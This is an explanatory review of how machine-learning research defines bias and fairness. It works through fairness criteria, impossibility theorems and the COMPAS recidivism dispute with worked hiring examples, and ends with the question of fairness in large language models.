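# Definitions of fairness and bias in machine learning, and why mitigation often misses the harm that motivated it

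## What "bias" and "fairness" refer to, and the steps from a harm to a fix

Machine learning programs find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones, instead of following hand-written rules. Lenders, employers, hospitals, courts and social media companies use them for decisions such as who gets a loan, an interview or bail, and which posts stay online. Researchers on fairness and bias study when these programs treat some social groups worse than others without justification, and how to correct them. They draw on statistics, computer science, law and moral philosophy, which use the words "fairness" and "bias" differently. Many researchers leave the words undefined. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from a ten-year period and found that 155 gave no working definition of "bias" beyond a mathematical or technical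 one.

### Classifiers, word embeddings and language models

Many of the systems in this literature are classifiers. A classifier uses observed facts about a case to guess something unobserved, such as whether a loan applicant with a given income and credit history will repay. To build one, developers give a learning algorithm a large set of past cases, each with its answer, called the label. The algorithm adjusts a formula until its guesses fit the labels well. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, explains that a classifier often works in two stages. It computes a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and then compares the score with a threshold. If the bank approves someone who then defaults, that is a false positive, and the lender loses money. If it turns away someone who would have repaid, that is a false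 negative, and the applicant loses a loan. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many harm the lender and how many harm applicants.

Software that handles language has to turn words into numbers. A word embedding does this by giving each word a position in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* describes a version in which the space typically has 300 dimensions. The positions come from statistics about which words appear near each other in a very large body of text, not from definitions that someone supplies. "Nurse" is near "doctor" because people use the two words in similar contexts, and it is closer than "engineer" to words for women for the same reason. Developers have used embeddings to build translation, search and many other tools.

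A language model computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. Chat assistants write their answers by choosing a word or fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Researchers can look for bias in the probabilities, such as whether "she" is more likely than "he" after a sentence about a nurse, or in what the model does when given a task.

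### What "bias" means

The word "bias" came into English through the game of bowls, where, according to Ghosh and Wilson, it meant the uneven weight that makes a ball curve. Statisticians kept this neutral idea of a pull to one side. An estimator, a procedure for estimating a quantity from data, is biased if its average result differs from the true value. The *Introduction* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan to the same textbook describes a shop whose predicted delivery times are consistently a few hours too early. This statistical bias has nothing to do with social groups. The three mostly avoid using "bias" for social disparities because disciplines understand the word differently.

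Learning algorithms need a bias of another kind. Any finite set of examples fits countless rules, and an algorithm with no preference among those rules would have no basis for a prediction about a new case. Designers therefore build in a preference, for simple rules or smooth curves, say, which computer scientists call inductive bias. Nobody wants to remove it. (The "bias term" that Google keeps apart from the other meanings in its machine-learning glossary is more mundane still: a constant that a model adds in its formula.)

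"Bias" can also describe a dataset that represents the world badly. The standard example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs widely used to train image classifiers. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) reports that about 45% of its images come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and that a classifier trained on it is markedly worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom when the picture comes from Pakistan or India. Even a dataset that accurately reflects the population can give a model few cases of a small group to learn from, as it might if pregnant people made up 5% of the adults in both a medical dataset and the population.

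The sense that matters most for the rest of the subject is unfair treatment of people. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave it an early and still influential definition in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996): a computer system is biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. Both adverbs carry weight. A random fault that might hit anyone is not systematic, and a lender that consistently refuses people with long records of unpaid debt may be systematic without being unfair. Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted such biases by where they come from:

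- Preexisting bias comes from institutions, customs or personal attitudes that were there before the system. A hiring tool that reproduces managers' low opinion of women has it.
- Technical bias comes from engineering limits and choices. If a booking screen has room for only a few flights, the rule that orders them can cost some airlines most of their customers.
- Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or the society around a system differ from what its designers assumed. A cash machine with long written instructions works badly in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read.

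A model can be free of statistical error and trained on representative data, yet still do harm because the world it accurately describes is unjust. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, use "bias" in a morally neutral sense, for any prior information a system has absorbed, and reserve "prejudice" for the harmful part. They argue that prejudice differs from other regularities only in its consequences, so no algorithm can find and remove it without knowledge of the society concerned. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition also requires human judgment, since someone has to decide what is unfair before applying it. Under that definition, "debiasing" removes an injustice, whereas removing all bias in Caliskan-Islam and her co-authors' sense would mean removing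 information, most of it harmless and much of it useful. Other researchers use "bias" for a political slant in a model's answers, which need not disadvantage any social group.

### What "fairness" adds

Fairness, in ordinary speech, is a judgement about whether a difference in treatment has a good enough reason, so a gap between groups does not by itself show that the treatment is unfair. *Introduction* discusses a 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery, which found that in many US cities the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share of White residents. Amazon replied that it had designed the service around efficiency and cost and that race was not an explicit factor. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan ask whether such a gap is justified and whether it is harmful. They remark that there would have been no similar outcry if Amazon had favoured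 ZIP codes ending in an odd digit. The actual pattern is troubling because of the history of racial segregation in American housing and because the service may prolong its effects.

Computer scientists also use "fairness" more narrowly, for a formula that a system either satisfies or does not, such as a requirement that it select the same share of each group. The delivery gap would violate such a formula, but so would a gap between any other two groups. The formula's inputs don't include the history that makes the delivery gap objectionable.

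### Two kinds of harm

Researchers usually explain why a gap is objectionable by distinguishing allocational from representational harms. *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, drew this distinction, and Crawford made it widely known in a keynote speech the same year. An allocational (or "allocative") harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds resources or opportunities from a social group. Crawford's example, as reported in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or misrepresents a group, or fails to recognise that it exists. Her example was Google Photos, which had labelled pictures of Black people as "gorillas". The label was harmful because it repeated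 an old slur, even though nobody lost a loan or a job through it.

Harms of allocation are easier to count than harms of representation. An allocation happens at a definite moment, so an auditor can count who got a mortgage. According to Packt Hub's summary of the keynote, representation affects attitudes and beliefs slowly and is harder to formalise and track. The same behaviour can cause both kinds of harm. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney reported that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. Such an advertisement is demeaning no matter who sees it, and it may also put off an employer who looks up an applicant. Researchers can measure the insult by counting advertisements, but to measure the lost jobs they have to find out what employers do after seeing them, which takes much more work.

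Unequal accuracy is harder to classify as allocational or representational harm, and the better guide is what the error does to the person in the particular use. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on language software, classifies differences in performance between groups as representational harm. But when a diagnostic tool misses more heart attacks in women, those women lose treatment, which looks like an allocational harm.

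### From a harm to a fix

Work on bias, whether in a university, a company or a regulator's office, moves through five steps, though its authors do not always spell them out:

1. Name the harm. Someone states what is happening to whom, and why it is wrong. This is the motivation.
2. Define the concept. "Bias" or "fairness" gets a meaning specific enough for the case.
3. Choose a measure, meaning a test or formula that turns the concept into a number.
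4. Intervene, by changing the data, the model, its output or the rule for acting on it.
5. Check the result, both on the measure and against the harm from the first step.

Two hypothetical cases from Suresh and Guttag show why a fix has to match the cause of the harm. A medical researcher trains a classifier on hospital records to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women. She suspects that the records include too few women who had heart attacks, so she collects more and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. A colleague is building a tool that predicts job candidates' suitability from their résumés, and it rates far fewer women than men as suitable. He also adds more examples of women, but theIT results don't change. His labels were human assessors' ratings of earlier candidates. If the assessors underrated women, training on more of their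 ratings would reinforce that bias in the model.

The same intervention worked when the problem was too little data but failed when the problem was the label. The colleague had a measure that exposed the failure. If he had only tested how well the tool predicted the assessors' ratings for each sex, the tool might have looked equally accurate for both, and he could have reported success.

### Three behaviours with one name

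Confusion about what "bias" means can start before anyone chooses an intervention. Blodgett and colleagues list three behaviours of language software, each of which researchers have presented as self-evident "racial bias".

"Bias" can refer to the position of names in a word embedding. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues adapted a psychological test that times how quickly people pair groups of words. In their version, a program measures how much closer each name lies to pleasant words ("love", "peace") than to unpleasant ones ("murder", "filth"), then compares the results for names common among European Americans and names common among African Americans. The European American names lay closer to the pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41 out of a maximum of 2. The same test gave 1.50 for flowers compared with insects, which is an ordinary association, so a large effect size alone does not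 show that an association is unjust.

At this stage the association has not harmed anyone, because an embedding makes no decisions. It harms people when someone builds it into a product, and those harmed are likely to be people who have the names. With hiring in mind, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated their test with names from a well-known field experiment. In that experiment, economists sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the name, and found that candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. The embedding showed the matching pattern. But Caliskan-Islam and colleagues assumed the link to hiring. They used closeness to pleasant words as a stand-in for an interview offer, and their test involved no employer or hiring tool.

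Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 systems that score how positive or emotional a text is, all entered in a competition by research teams. They wrote sentence templates such as "The conversation with [name] was heartbreaking" and filled them with African American and European American names. Of the 36 systems that scored how positive a sentence was, 29 gave consistently higher scores to sentences with European American names, four favoured African American names, and three showed no significant difference. The gaps were small, averaging around 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. As Kiritchenko and Mohammad acknowledge, whether a gap of that size matters depends on the application. If a company used such scores to sort customer comments about its staff, the person at risk would be the employee named in the comment,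 whatever the customer's race.

Toxicity detection can harm the people whose posts it screens. Platforms use classifiers to find abusive posts. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained such classifiers on five collections of tweets that people had labelled for abuse, then compared their predictions for tweets in African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, and tweets in Standard American English. Classifiers from all five collections tended to flag the African-American English tweets as abusive at substantially higher rates. If a platform deleted what the classifier flagged, Black users would lose posts that broke no rule, even though they belong to a group that is often the target of abuse and that the software is meant to protect. Losing a place to speak is an allocational harm, and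 treating a dialect as offensive in itself is also a representational harm.

A sentiment system could score a White customer's complaint more harshly because it names an employee called Latisha, while a toxicity filter lets the same complaint through. The filter could instead flag a Black user's remark about the weather that contains no name but is written in African-American English. These errors harm different people and need different fixes. Engineers can move the names within the embedding, or retrain the sentiment system on sentences with the two groups' names swapped. Neither change affects the labels from which a toxicity classifier learned to treat a dialect as abuse. Changing how people label the data is more promising for that problem. Blodgett and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators who first received information about dialect differences were significantly less likely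 to mark tweets with features of African-American English as offensive.

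## Mathematical definitions of a fair decision, and why they conflict

People who agree on which behaviour to examine can still disagree about what would make it fair. The clearest case is a program that makes yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to hire or detain them. Researchers have proposed many formulas for fairness in such decisions, and several of the best known contradict one another. The problem predates machine learning. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once, as Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*.

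### Two groups of applicants

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. In group A, 50 are qualified, meaning they would do the job well, and in group B, 20 are. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. The employer's program selects 50 people from A, 40 of them qualified, and 20 from B, 16 of them qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
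| Qualified and rejected (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified and selected (false positives) | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 40 | 76 |

Most fairness formulas divide some of these counts by a total and compare the results for the two groups. They differ mainly in whether that total is everyone who applied, everyone who was qualified, or everyone who got the job.

### Criteria that compare groups

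Demographic parity (also "statistical parity") requires that the program select the same share of each group. With P for probability and the bar for "given",

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B).

Here the rates are 50% and 20%, so the program fails. This criterion addresses the complaint that a group gets too few of the places. It ignores who is qualified, which suits someone who wants places spread across groups or who distrusts the employer's idea of "qualified". Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predictions of crime.

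American "disparate impact" cases also start from unequal outcomes, but whether those outcomes are lawful depends on the reason for them. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which ruled out most of its Black employees. The Supreme Court found the rule illegal because a diploma had little to do with doing the job. The same gap would have been lawful if the diploma had been necessary for the work.

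Equal opportunity, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, considers only the qualified:

P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B).

This probability is the true positive rate. It is 80% in both groups (40 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 20 in group B), so the program passes. Someone who appeals to this criterion is saying, "I could have done the job, and people like me had a worse chance than equally able people in the other group."

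Equalised odds adds a second equation, for the unqualified:

P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B).

These false positive rates are 20% for A (10 out of 50) and 5% for B (4 out of 80), so an unqualified member of A is four times as likely to get the job as an unqualified member of B. Few people would object to that in hiring, but it would be the most serious complaint if "selected" meant "kept in jail" and "unqualified" meant "would not have committed a crime". For this reason Corbett-Davies and Goel, who write mainly about bail, describe equal opportunity as equality of false positive rates.

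Predictive parity starts from the people selected and asks how they turn out:

P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B).

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, or PPV. It is 80% in both groups, so the program passes. If selected members of B succeeded more often than selected members of A, members of B could complain that they had been held to a higher standard. If they succeeded less often, managers would have a reason to trust new colleagues from B less.

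Calibration makes a similar demand of scores. For every score s,

P(qualified | score s, A) = P(qualified | score s, B).

A stricter version also requires the share to equal the score, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are qualified. Suppose the employer's program gives a score of 0.8 to 50 members of A and 20 members of B, 0.2 to the rest of A and 0.05 to the rest of B, and selects everyone above 0.5. This produces the counts in the table. The scores are calibrated because 80% of the people with 0.8 are qualified in either group, as are 10 of the 50 members of A with 0.2 and 4 of the 80 members of B with 0.05. The selections also satisfy predictive parity, but Chouldechova points out that calibration does not guarantee this, because the people above the threshold may have different mixes of scores in the two groups.

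### Criteria about a single person

An employer could meet any of these equations and still treat individuals carelessly, since each equation constrains only totals. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, requires that similar people get similar treatment. In mathematical terms, for any two applicants x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y),

where f(x) is the chance that x gets the job, d(x, y) measures how different the two are for the purpose of this job, and L is a constant. The complaint it expresses is "someone just like me was hired". Nearly all the difficulty lies in d. If two applicants differ only in the school they attended, somebody has to decide whether that makes them different, and the formula gives no help.

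*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) proves that a rule with only definite answers, such as yes and no, will treat some pair of nearly identical people differently, because the threshold between answers has to fall somewhere. Dwork and colleagues allow for this by letting the rule give probabilities, which can change gradually from one applicant to the next.

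Counterfactual fairness, from Matt Kusner and colleagues in 2017, compares each person with an imagined version of the same person in the other group. For an applicant with features x who belongs to group A,

P(selected if in A | x, A) = P(selected if in B | x, A).

Testing a woman's complaint that "I would have got the job if I had been a man" requires imagining the application she would have submitted as a man, not just changing one entry on her form. If girls in her town could not attend the technical school, she might have had a different education had she been born a boy, and the imagined application has to include it. The test therefore needs a causal model, a set of claims about what causes what, and two experts with different models can reach opposite verdicts on the same decision.

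A cruder idea is to hide the protected attribute from the program. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this anti-classification (others call it fairness through unawareness), and they show that it can make predictions less fair by other standards. Their example is COMPAS, a commercial score that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, but the standard score did not take sex into account. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, so a judge who relied on the score would have detained some women while releasing men who posed a higher risk. Wisconsin scores men and women separately to avoid this.

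### Closing one gap opens another

The applicant program satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but not demographic parity or equalised odds. An employer who tried to fix these two failures would have difficulty.

To equalise selection rates, the employer could take 30 more people from group B. Only four qualified members of B remain, so at least 26 of the 30 would be unqualified, and at most 40% of those selected from B would be qualified. The employer could instead keep only 20 of the 50 people selected from A, chosen at random. About 16 of them would be qualified, which preserves predictive parity. But about 24 qualified members of A would lose their jobs without anyone in B gaining one, and A's true positive rate would fall to about 32%.

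To equalise false positive rates without changing decisions about group A, the employer would have to select 16 of the 80 unqualified people in B instead of four. The program would then satisfy equalised odds, but half of the people it selected from B would be unqualified.

| Decision rule (figures for A / B) | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
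|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 50% / 20% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% | 80% / 80% |
| Take 30 more from B, best case | 50% / 50% | 80% / 100% | 20% / 37.5% | 80% / 40% |
| Cut A to 20 at random | 20% / 20% | 32% / 80% | 8% / 5% | 80% / 80% |
| Take 12 more unqualified people from B | 50% / 32% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 50% |
| Perfect prediction | 50% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

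The program in the last row makes no mistakes. It satisfies every definition except demographic parity, which it fails because the groups contain different numbers of qualified people.

### Why a cleverer program would not help

Chouldechova showed that the conflict follows from arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, which is the share of qualified people whom the program rejects. Then

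true positives = p × (1 − FNR) × N

false positives = (1 − p) × FPR × N.

The positive predictive value is the share of true positives among all those selected, so the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the second line by the first, setting the result equal to that ratio and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. The second and third factors are the same for both groups because the program satisfies predictive parity and equal opportunity. The first factor is four times as large for group A, so its false positive rate is too. That factor depends only on the base rate, so changing the program can't alter it.

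The identity leaves a small loophole. A program that never selected an unqualified person would have a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, whatever the base rates, even if it missed a fifth of the qualified people in each. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, close it by considering scores and requiring calibration at every level, including the scores of people who would be rejected. They set three conditions:

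- The scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that a score of 0.3 means 30%.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or if the available facts allow perfect prediction. The heart of the proof fits into the applicant example. Call the average score of unqualified people u and that of qualified people q. By the second and third conditions, u and q are the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its base rate. So for group A

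0.5u + 0.5q = 0.5,

and for group B

0.8u + 0.2q = 0.2.

The only solution is u = 0 and q = 1, which is perfect prediction. If both groups had a base rate of 50%, the two equations would be identical and many pairs of averages would satisfy them. The employer's scores are calibrated but not perfect, so the two groups' averages can't match for both qualified and unqualified people. Qualified people have similar averages, 0.68 in A and 0.65 in B, but unqualified people average 0.32 in A and only 0.09 in B.

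The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software, whether or not the scorer knows which group a person belongs to.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds and calibration when base rates differ. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. If the applicant program satisfied equalised odds, the selection rates would differ by (0.5 − 0.2) × (TPR − FPR), which is zero only when qualified and unqualified people have the same chance of selection. Strict calibration rules out equal average scores because each group's average has to equal its own base rate. Matsui Smola and Smola combine these results in one theorem. When base rates differ, no score that is informative but imperfect can satisfy more than one of three notions: the same distribution of scores in each group, the same distribution among people with the same outcome,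 and the same meaning for each score.

### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems came out of a public dispute. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and the program's developer, Northpointe, denied this.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County with later court and jail records. Judges there saw the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated scores of 5 or higher, which Northpointe labels "medium" or "high", as predictions that the person would reoffend. A "positive" prediction is therefore unfavorable to the person in this case.

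| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its argument on the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get the higher-risk label. Northpointe cited the last row, and other critics showed that the scores were roughly calibrated. The two sides mostly agreed on the figures but used different measures of fairness. ProPublica's measure addresses the concern of a defendant who would not reoffend and wants the same chance of a good label as anyone else, while Northpointe's addresses that of a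 judge who wants to know whether "high risk" means the same thing for every defendant.

Chouldechova's identity, which relates the rows, gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 45% for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 23% for white defendants. Because the base rates differ (51% and 39%), any tool with equal PPVs below 100% would have had unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

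But the base rates do not explain the whole gap. If Black defendants had the same PPV and false negative rate as white defendants, the identity would have given them a false positive rate of 38%. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS labelled 72% of Black reoffenders as higher risk, against 52% of white reoffenders. Labelling more people in one group as higher risk also tends to include more who would not have reoffended. Some imbalance was therefore unavoidable, but not one of this size and pattern. A stricter cut-off would not have removed it. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly scored "high".

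The data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this lowers the PPVs, which Northpointe relied on in its defence, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

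How much the error rates matter depends on what a court does with the label. Chouldechova imagines a simple policy under which people labelled high risk get a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalties for the two groups then differ by

(long penalty − short penalty) × (difference in false positive rates).

If a high-risk label added a year in custody, the COMPAS figures would mean that a Black defendant who would not have reoffended spent, on average, 11 more weeks in custody than a comparable white defendant. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra help, where a false positive may benefit the person.

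### Whether to trust the labels

The argument so far depends on the records showing who is qualified and who reoffended, but ProPublica's records show who was arrested. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, a model trained on arrests will exaggerate that group's risk, and most of the formulas above will compare its predictions with the same distorted arrest records.

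Friedler and colleagues built a theory around this problem. They separate the qualities on which a decision-maker would like to base a decision, such as a student's perseverance, from what anyone can observe, such as the answers to a survey about perseverance. Since nobody can check the first directly, any claim to fairness depends on an assumption about how the two relate. They describe two such "worldviews":

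- "What you see is what you get": the observations reflect the real qualities accurately enough.
- "We're all equal": the groups are alike in the real qualities, so any gap in the observations comes from the way people were measured. In another version the groups do differ, but for reasons outside their members' control, such as bad schools, which the decision should disregard.

A rule that treats people with similar records similarly is fair under the assumption "what you see is what you get", and a rule that gives the groups similar results avoids discrimination under "we're all equal". Neither guarantee holds under the other assumption. For example, if the groups do differ in the relevant quality and a college admits them at equal rates anyway, able members of the stronger group lose places to less able members of the other.

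The choice can change whether the applicant program counts as fair. Suppose group B really has 50 qualified members, as A does, but the employer's records wrongly mark 30 of them as unqualified. According to those records, the program satisfies equal opportunity exactly. But it selected only 20 people from B, so it selected at most 40% of B's qualified applicants, against 80% of A's.

The two worldviews are best treated as the ends of a range. Friedler and colleagues mention that groups may differ somewhat while the records exaggerate the difference. Evidence can narrow the range in particular cases. They cite research showing that some verbal questions in the SAT, the American college admissions test, worked differently for Black test-takers, which is a reason to doubt that the scores measured ability equally well across groups. For crime, Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests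 for violence, which researchers believe are less affected by unequal policing than arrests for minor drug offences. In the Broward data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. A gap therefore remains on this measure, although rearrest is still an imperfect record of who committed a crime.

### Whether the formulas measure fairness

Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude more bluntly that the theorems show a conflict between bad definitions of fairness, not good ones. In their view, a fair decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applies the same threshold to everyone. For bail, the right threshold is the harm of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, a judge should detain people whose risk is at least 50%.

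A single threshold usually produces unequal error rates. The applicant program already uses one, giving the job to everyone who scores above 0.5. One in five people with a score of 0.8 is unqualified, and half of group A but only a fifth of group B have that score, so the groups' false positive rates differ. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they depend heavily on how many strong and weak candidates each group has. To find out whether an employer holds two groups to the same standard, one has to look at the people who were only just accepted or rejected.

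Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the drawback of parity with the risk of violent reoffending in Broward County. If the best threshold for detention were a 25% risk, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to detain Black defendants above 17% and white defendants above 31%.

As printed, that is the reverse of what the argument requires.

Black defendants have the higher false positive rate, and lowering it requires a higher threshold for them. In the paper's discussion, white defendants also face the stricter rule. The two figures must therefore be swapped, making the threshold 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. White defendants with a risk between 17% and 25% would then be jailed needlessly, while more high-risk Black defendants would go free. The people harmed would often be those defendants' own neighbours, since most violent crime happens between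 people who know each other.

False positive rates can improve when predictions get worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores of Black defendants less precise by grouping low-risk people with high-risk people and giving everyone in a group its average score. The false positive rates became equal once those scores were barely better than chance.

They also criticise calibration. A bank that wanted to refuse Black applicants could score everyone by postcode alone. If Black and white residents of each area defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could still turn away creditworthy Black applicants because they lived in areas with many defaults. Their own proposal needs accurate estimates of risk, which biased labels can spoil, and it assumes that a mistake does about the same harm whoever suffers it. They accept that if detention does more damage in Black communities,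 different thresholds might be justified.

The philosopher Brian Hedden reached a similar conclusion in 2021 with a thought experiment. Each person in two rooms holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A program reports that chance as the person's score and predicts heads whenever it is above 50%. No program could predict better, and this one ignores which room a person is in. Yet if the rooms contain different mixes of coins, it can violate every standard group criterion except calibration. Hedden concludes that none of the others is necessary for fairness. Marking the coins with the applicants' scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05 reproduces the unequal false positive rates. The argument shows that a gap in error rates does not prove unfairness. It does less to settle whether a gap is good evidence of unfairness in practice, where people's true risks are unknown and the groups,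 unlike the rooms, have a history.

In 2020, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued that error rates can help identify unfairness. In her view, predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness concerns how the judge should treat the defendant. The balance between false positives and false negatives bears on treatment because it reflects which mistake was considered more acceptable. If the balance differs between groups, the system may be giving less weight to one group's interests. COMPAS made 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, but 349 and 461 among white defendants. Its errors therefore more often overstated risk for Black defendants and understated it for white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a sign of unfairness but not proof, and this caution is necessary because a single threshold can also produce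 different balances in groups with different risks.

### Changing more than the decision

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects that all these criteria assess one decision in isolation, such as whether to detain a defendant, without addressing the inequality that preceded it or the consequences that follow. A college that holds all applicants to the same test-score standard satisfies this "formal" equality but passes on the effects of unequal schools. Green recommends reducing both the social disparities that feed into decisions and the harm to people who receive unfavorable ones.

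The formulas show why this could work. Better schools or safer neighbourhoods would bring the base rates closer together, which would reduce the conflict between criteria. Milder consequences would reduce the other factor in Chouldechova's penalty formula, the extra penalty that comes with a high-risk label. If the label added a week instead of a year, the same gap in false positive rates would add an average of a day and a half, instead of 11 weeks, to the penalty for Black defendants who would not have reoffended. But these changes take time. A judge with a defendant in court tomorrow still has to choose a threshold, and the theorems still apply to that choice.

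Base rates may also respond to the decisions. If members of group B see that employers rarely reward a qualification, fewer may try to get one. The classic theorems treat each group's behaviour as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption, so the base rate depends partly on the decision rule.

### Coming close

The theorems concern exact equality, which few regulators or employers would demand. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that slightly relaxing the requirements allows a large set of models to satisfy seemingly incompatible criteria. Small differences in base rates create only small conflicts between the criteria. If 45% of group B were qualified instead of 20%, the applicant program could keep its true positive rates and PPVs at 80% in both groups, with false positive rates of 20% for group A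 and 16% for group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which shows that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the case must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction. It does not rule out gaps of a few percentage points.

As a rough test using ProPublica's counts, suppose a court relabelled as low risk a random 35% of the Black defendants labelled higher risk. Their false positive rate would fall to 29%, against 23% for white defendants. Their true positive rate would be 47%, against 52%, and their PPV would stay at 63%, against 59%. All three gaps would be below six points. But 44% of the Black defendants labelled low risk would reoffend, up from 35%, while the figure for white defendants would remain 29%. The low-risk label would be much less informative for Black defendants, and checking only the first three measures would not reveal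 this.

Whether two groups' error rates count as close also depends on whether we take their difference or their ratio. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) uses the ratio of the groups' risks. A small difference can be misleading when errors are rare but serious. False positive rates of 0.4% and 0.1% differ by only 0.3 percentage points, but one group suffers the error four times as often, as in the applicant example.

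According to Matsui Smola and Smola, adding more criteria does not guarantee fairness either. They consider the many criteria that compare the average of some quantity in two groups, such as the share selected. They represent the full difference between the groups' data as a vector in a space with very many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion holds if the vector is at right angles to its direction. A finite list covers only some directions, so the groups' data can still differ when every listed criterion holds, and a further criterion pointing along the vector will then fail. This is true even when base rates are equal. They also show that well-chosen criteria reduce the worst remaining difference as the list grows.

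The theorem is sound, but its use of "unfair" means only that the groups differ in some measurable way. The violated criterion might concern something nobody has reason to care about. Deciding which differences matter takes a moral argument like the one Hedden, Hellman and Green are having.

### General-purpose language models

All these definitions were made for a program with one task, a known population and a yes-or-no answer. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the definitions extend to large language models (LLMs), which people use to draft emails, answer questions and write software as well as to assess résumés. It concludes that no LLM can be fair in general by any of these standards, and that better data or testing would not change this.

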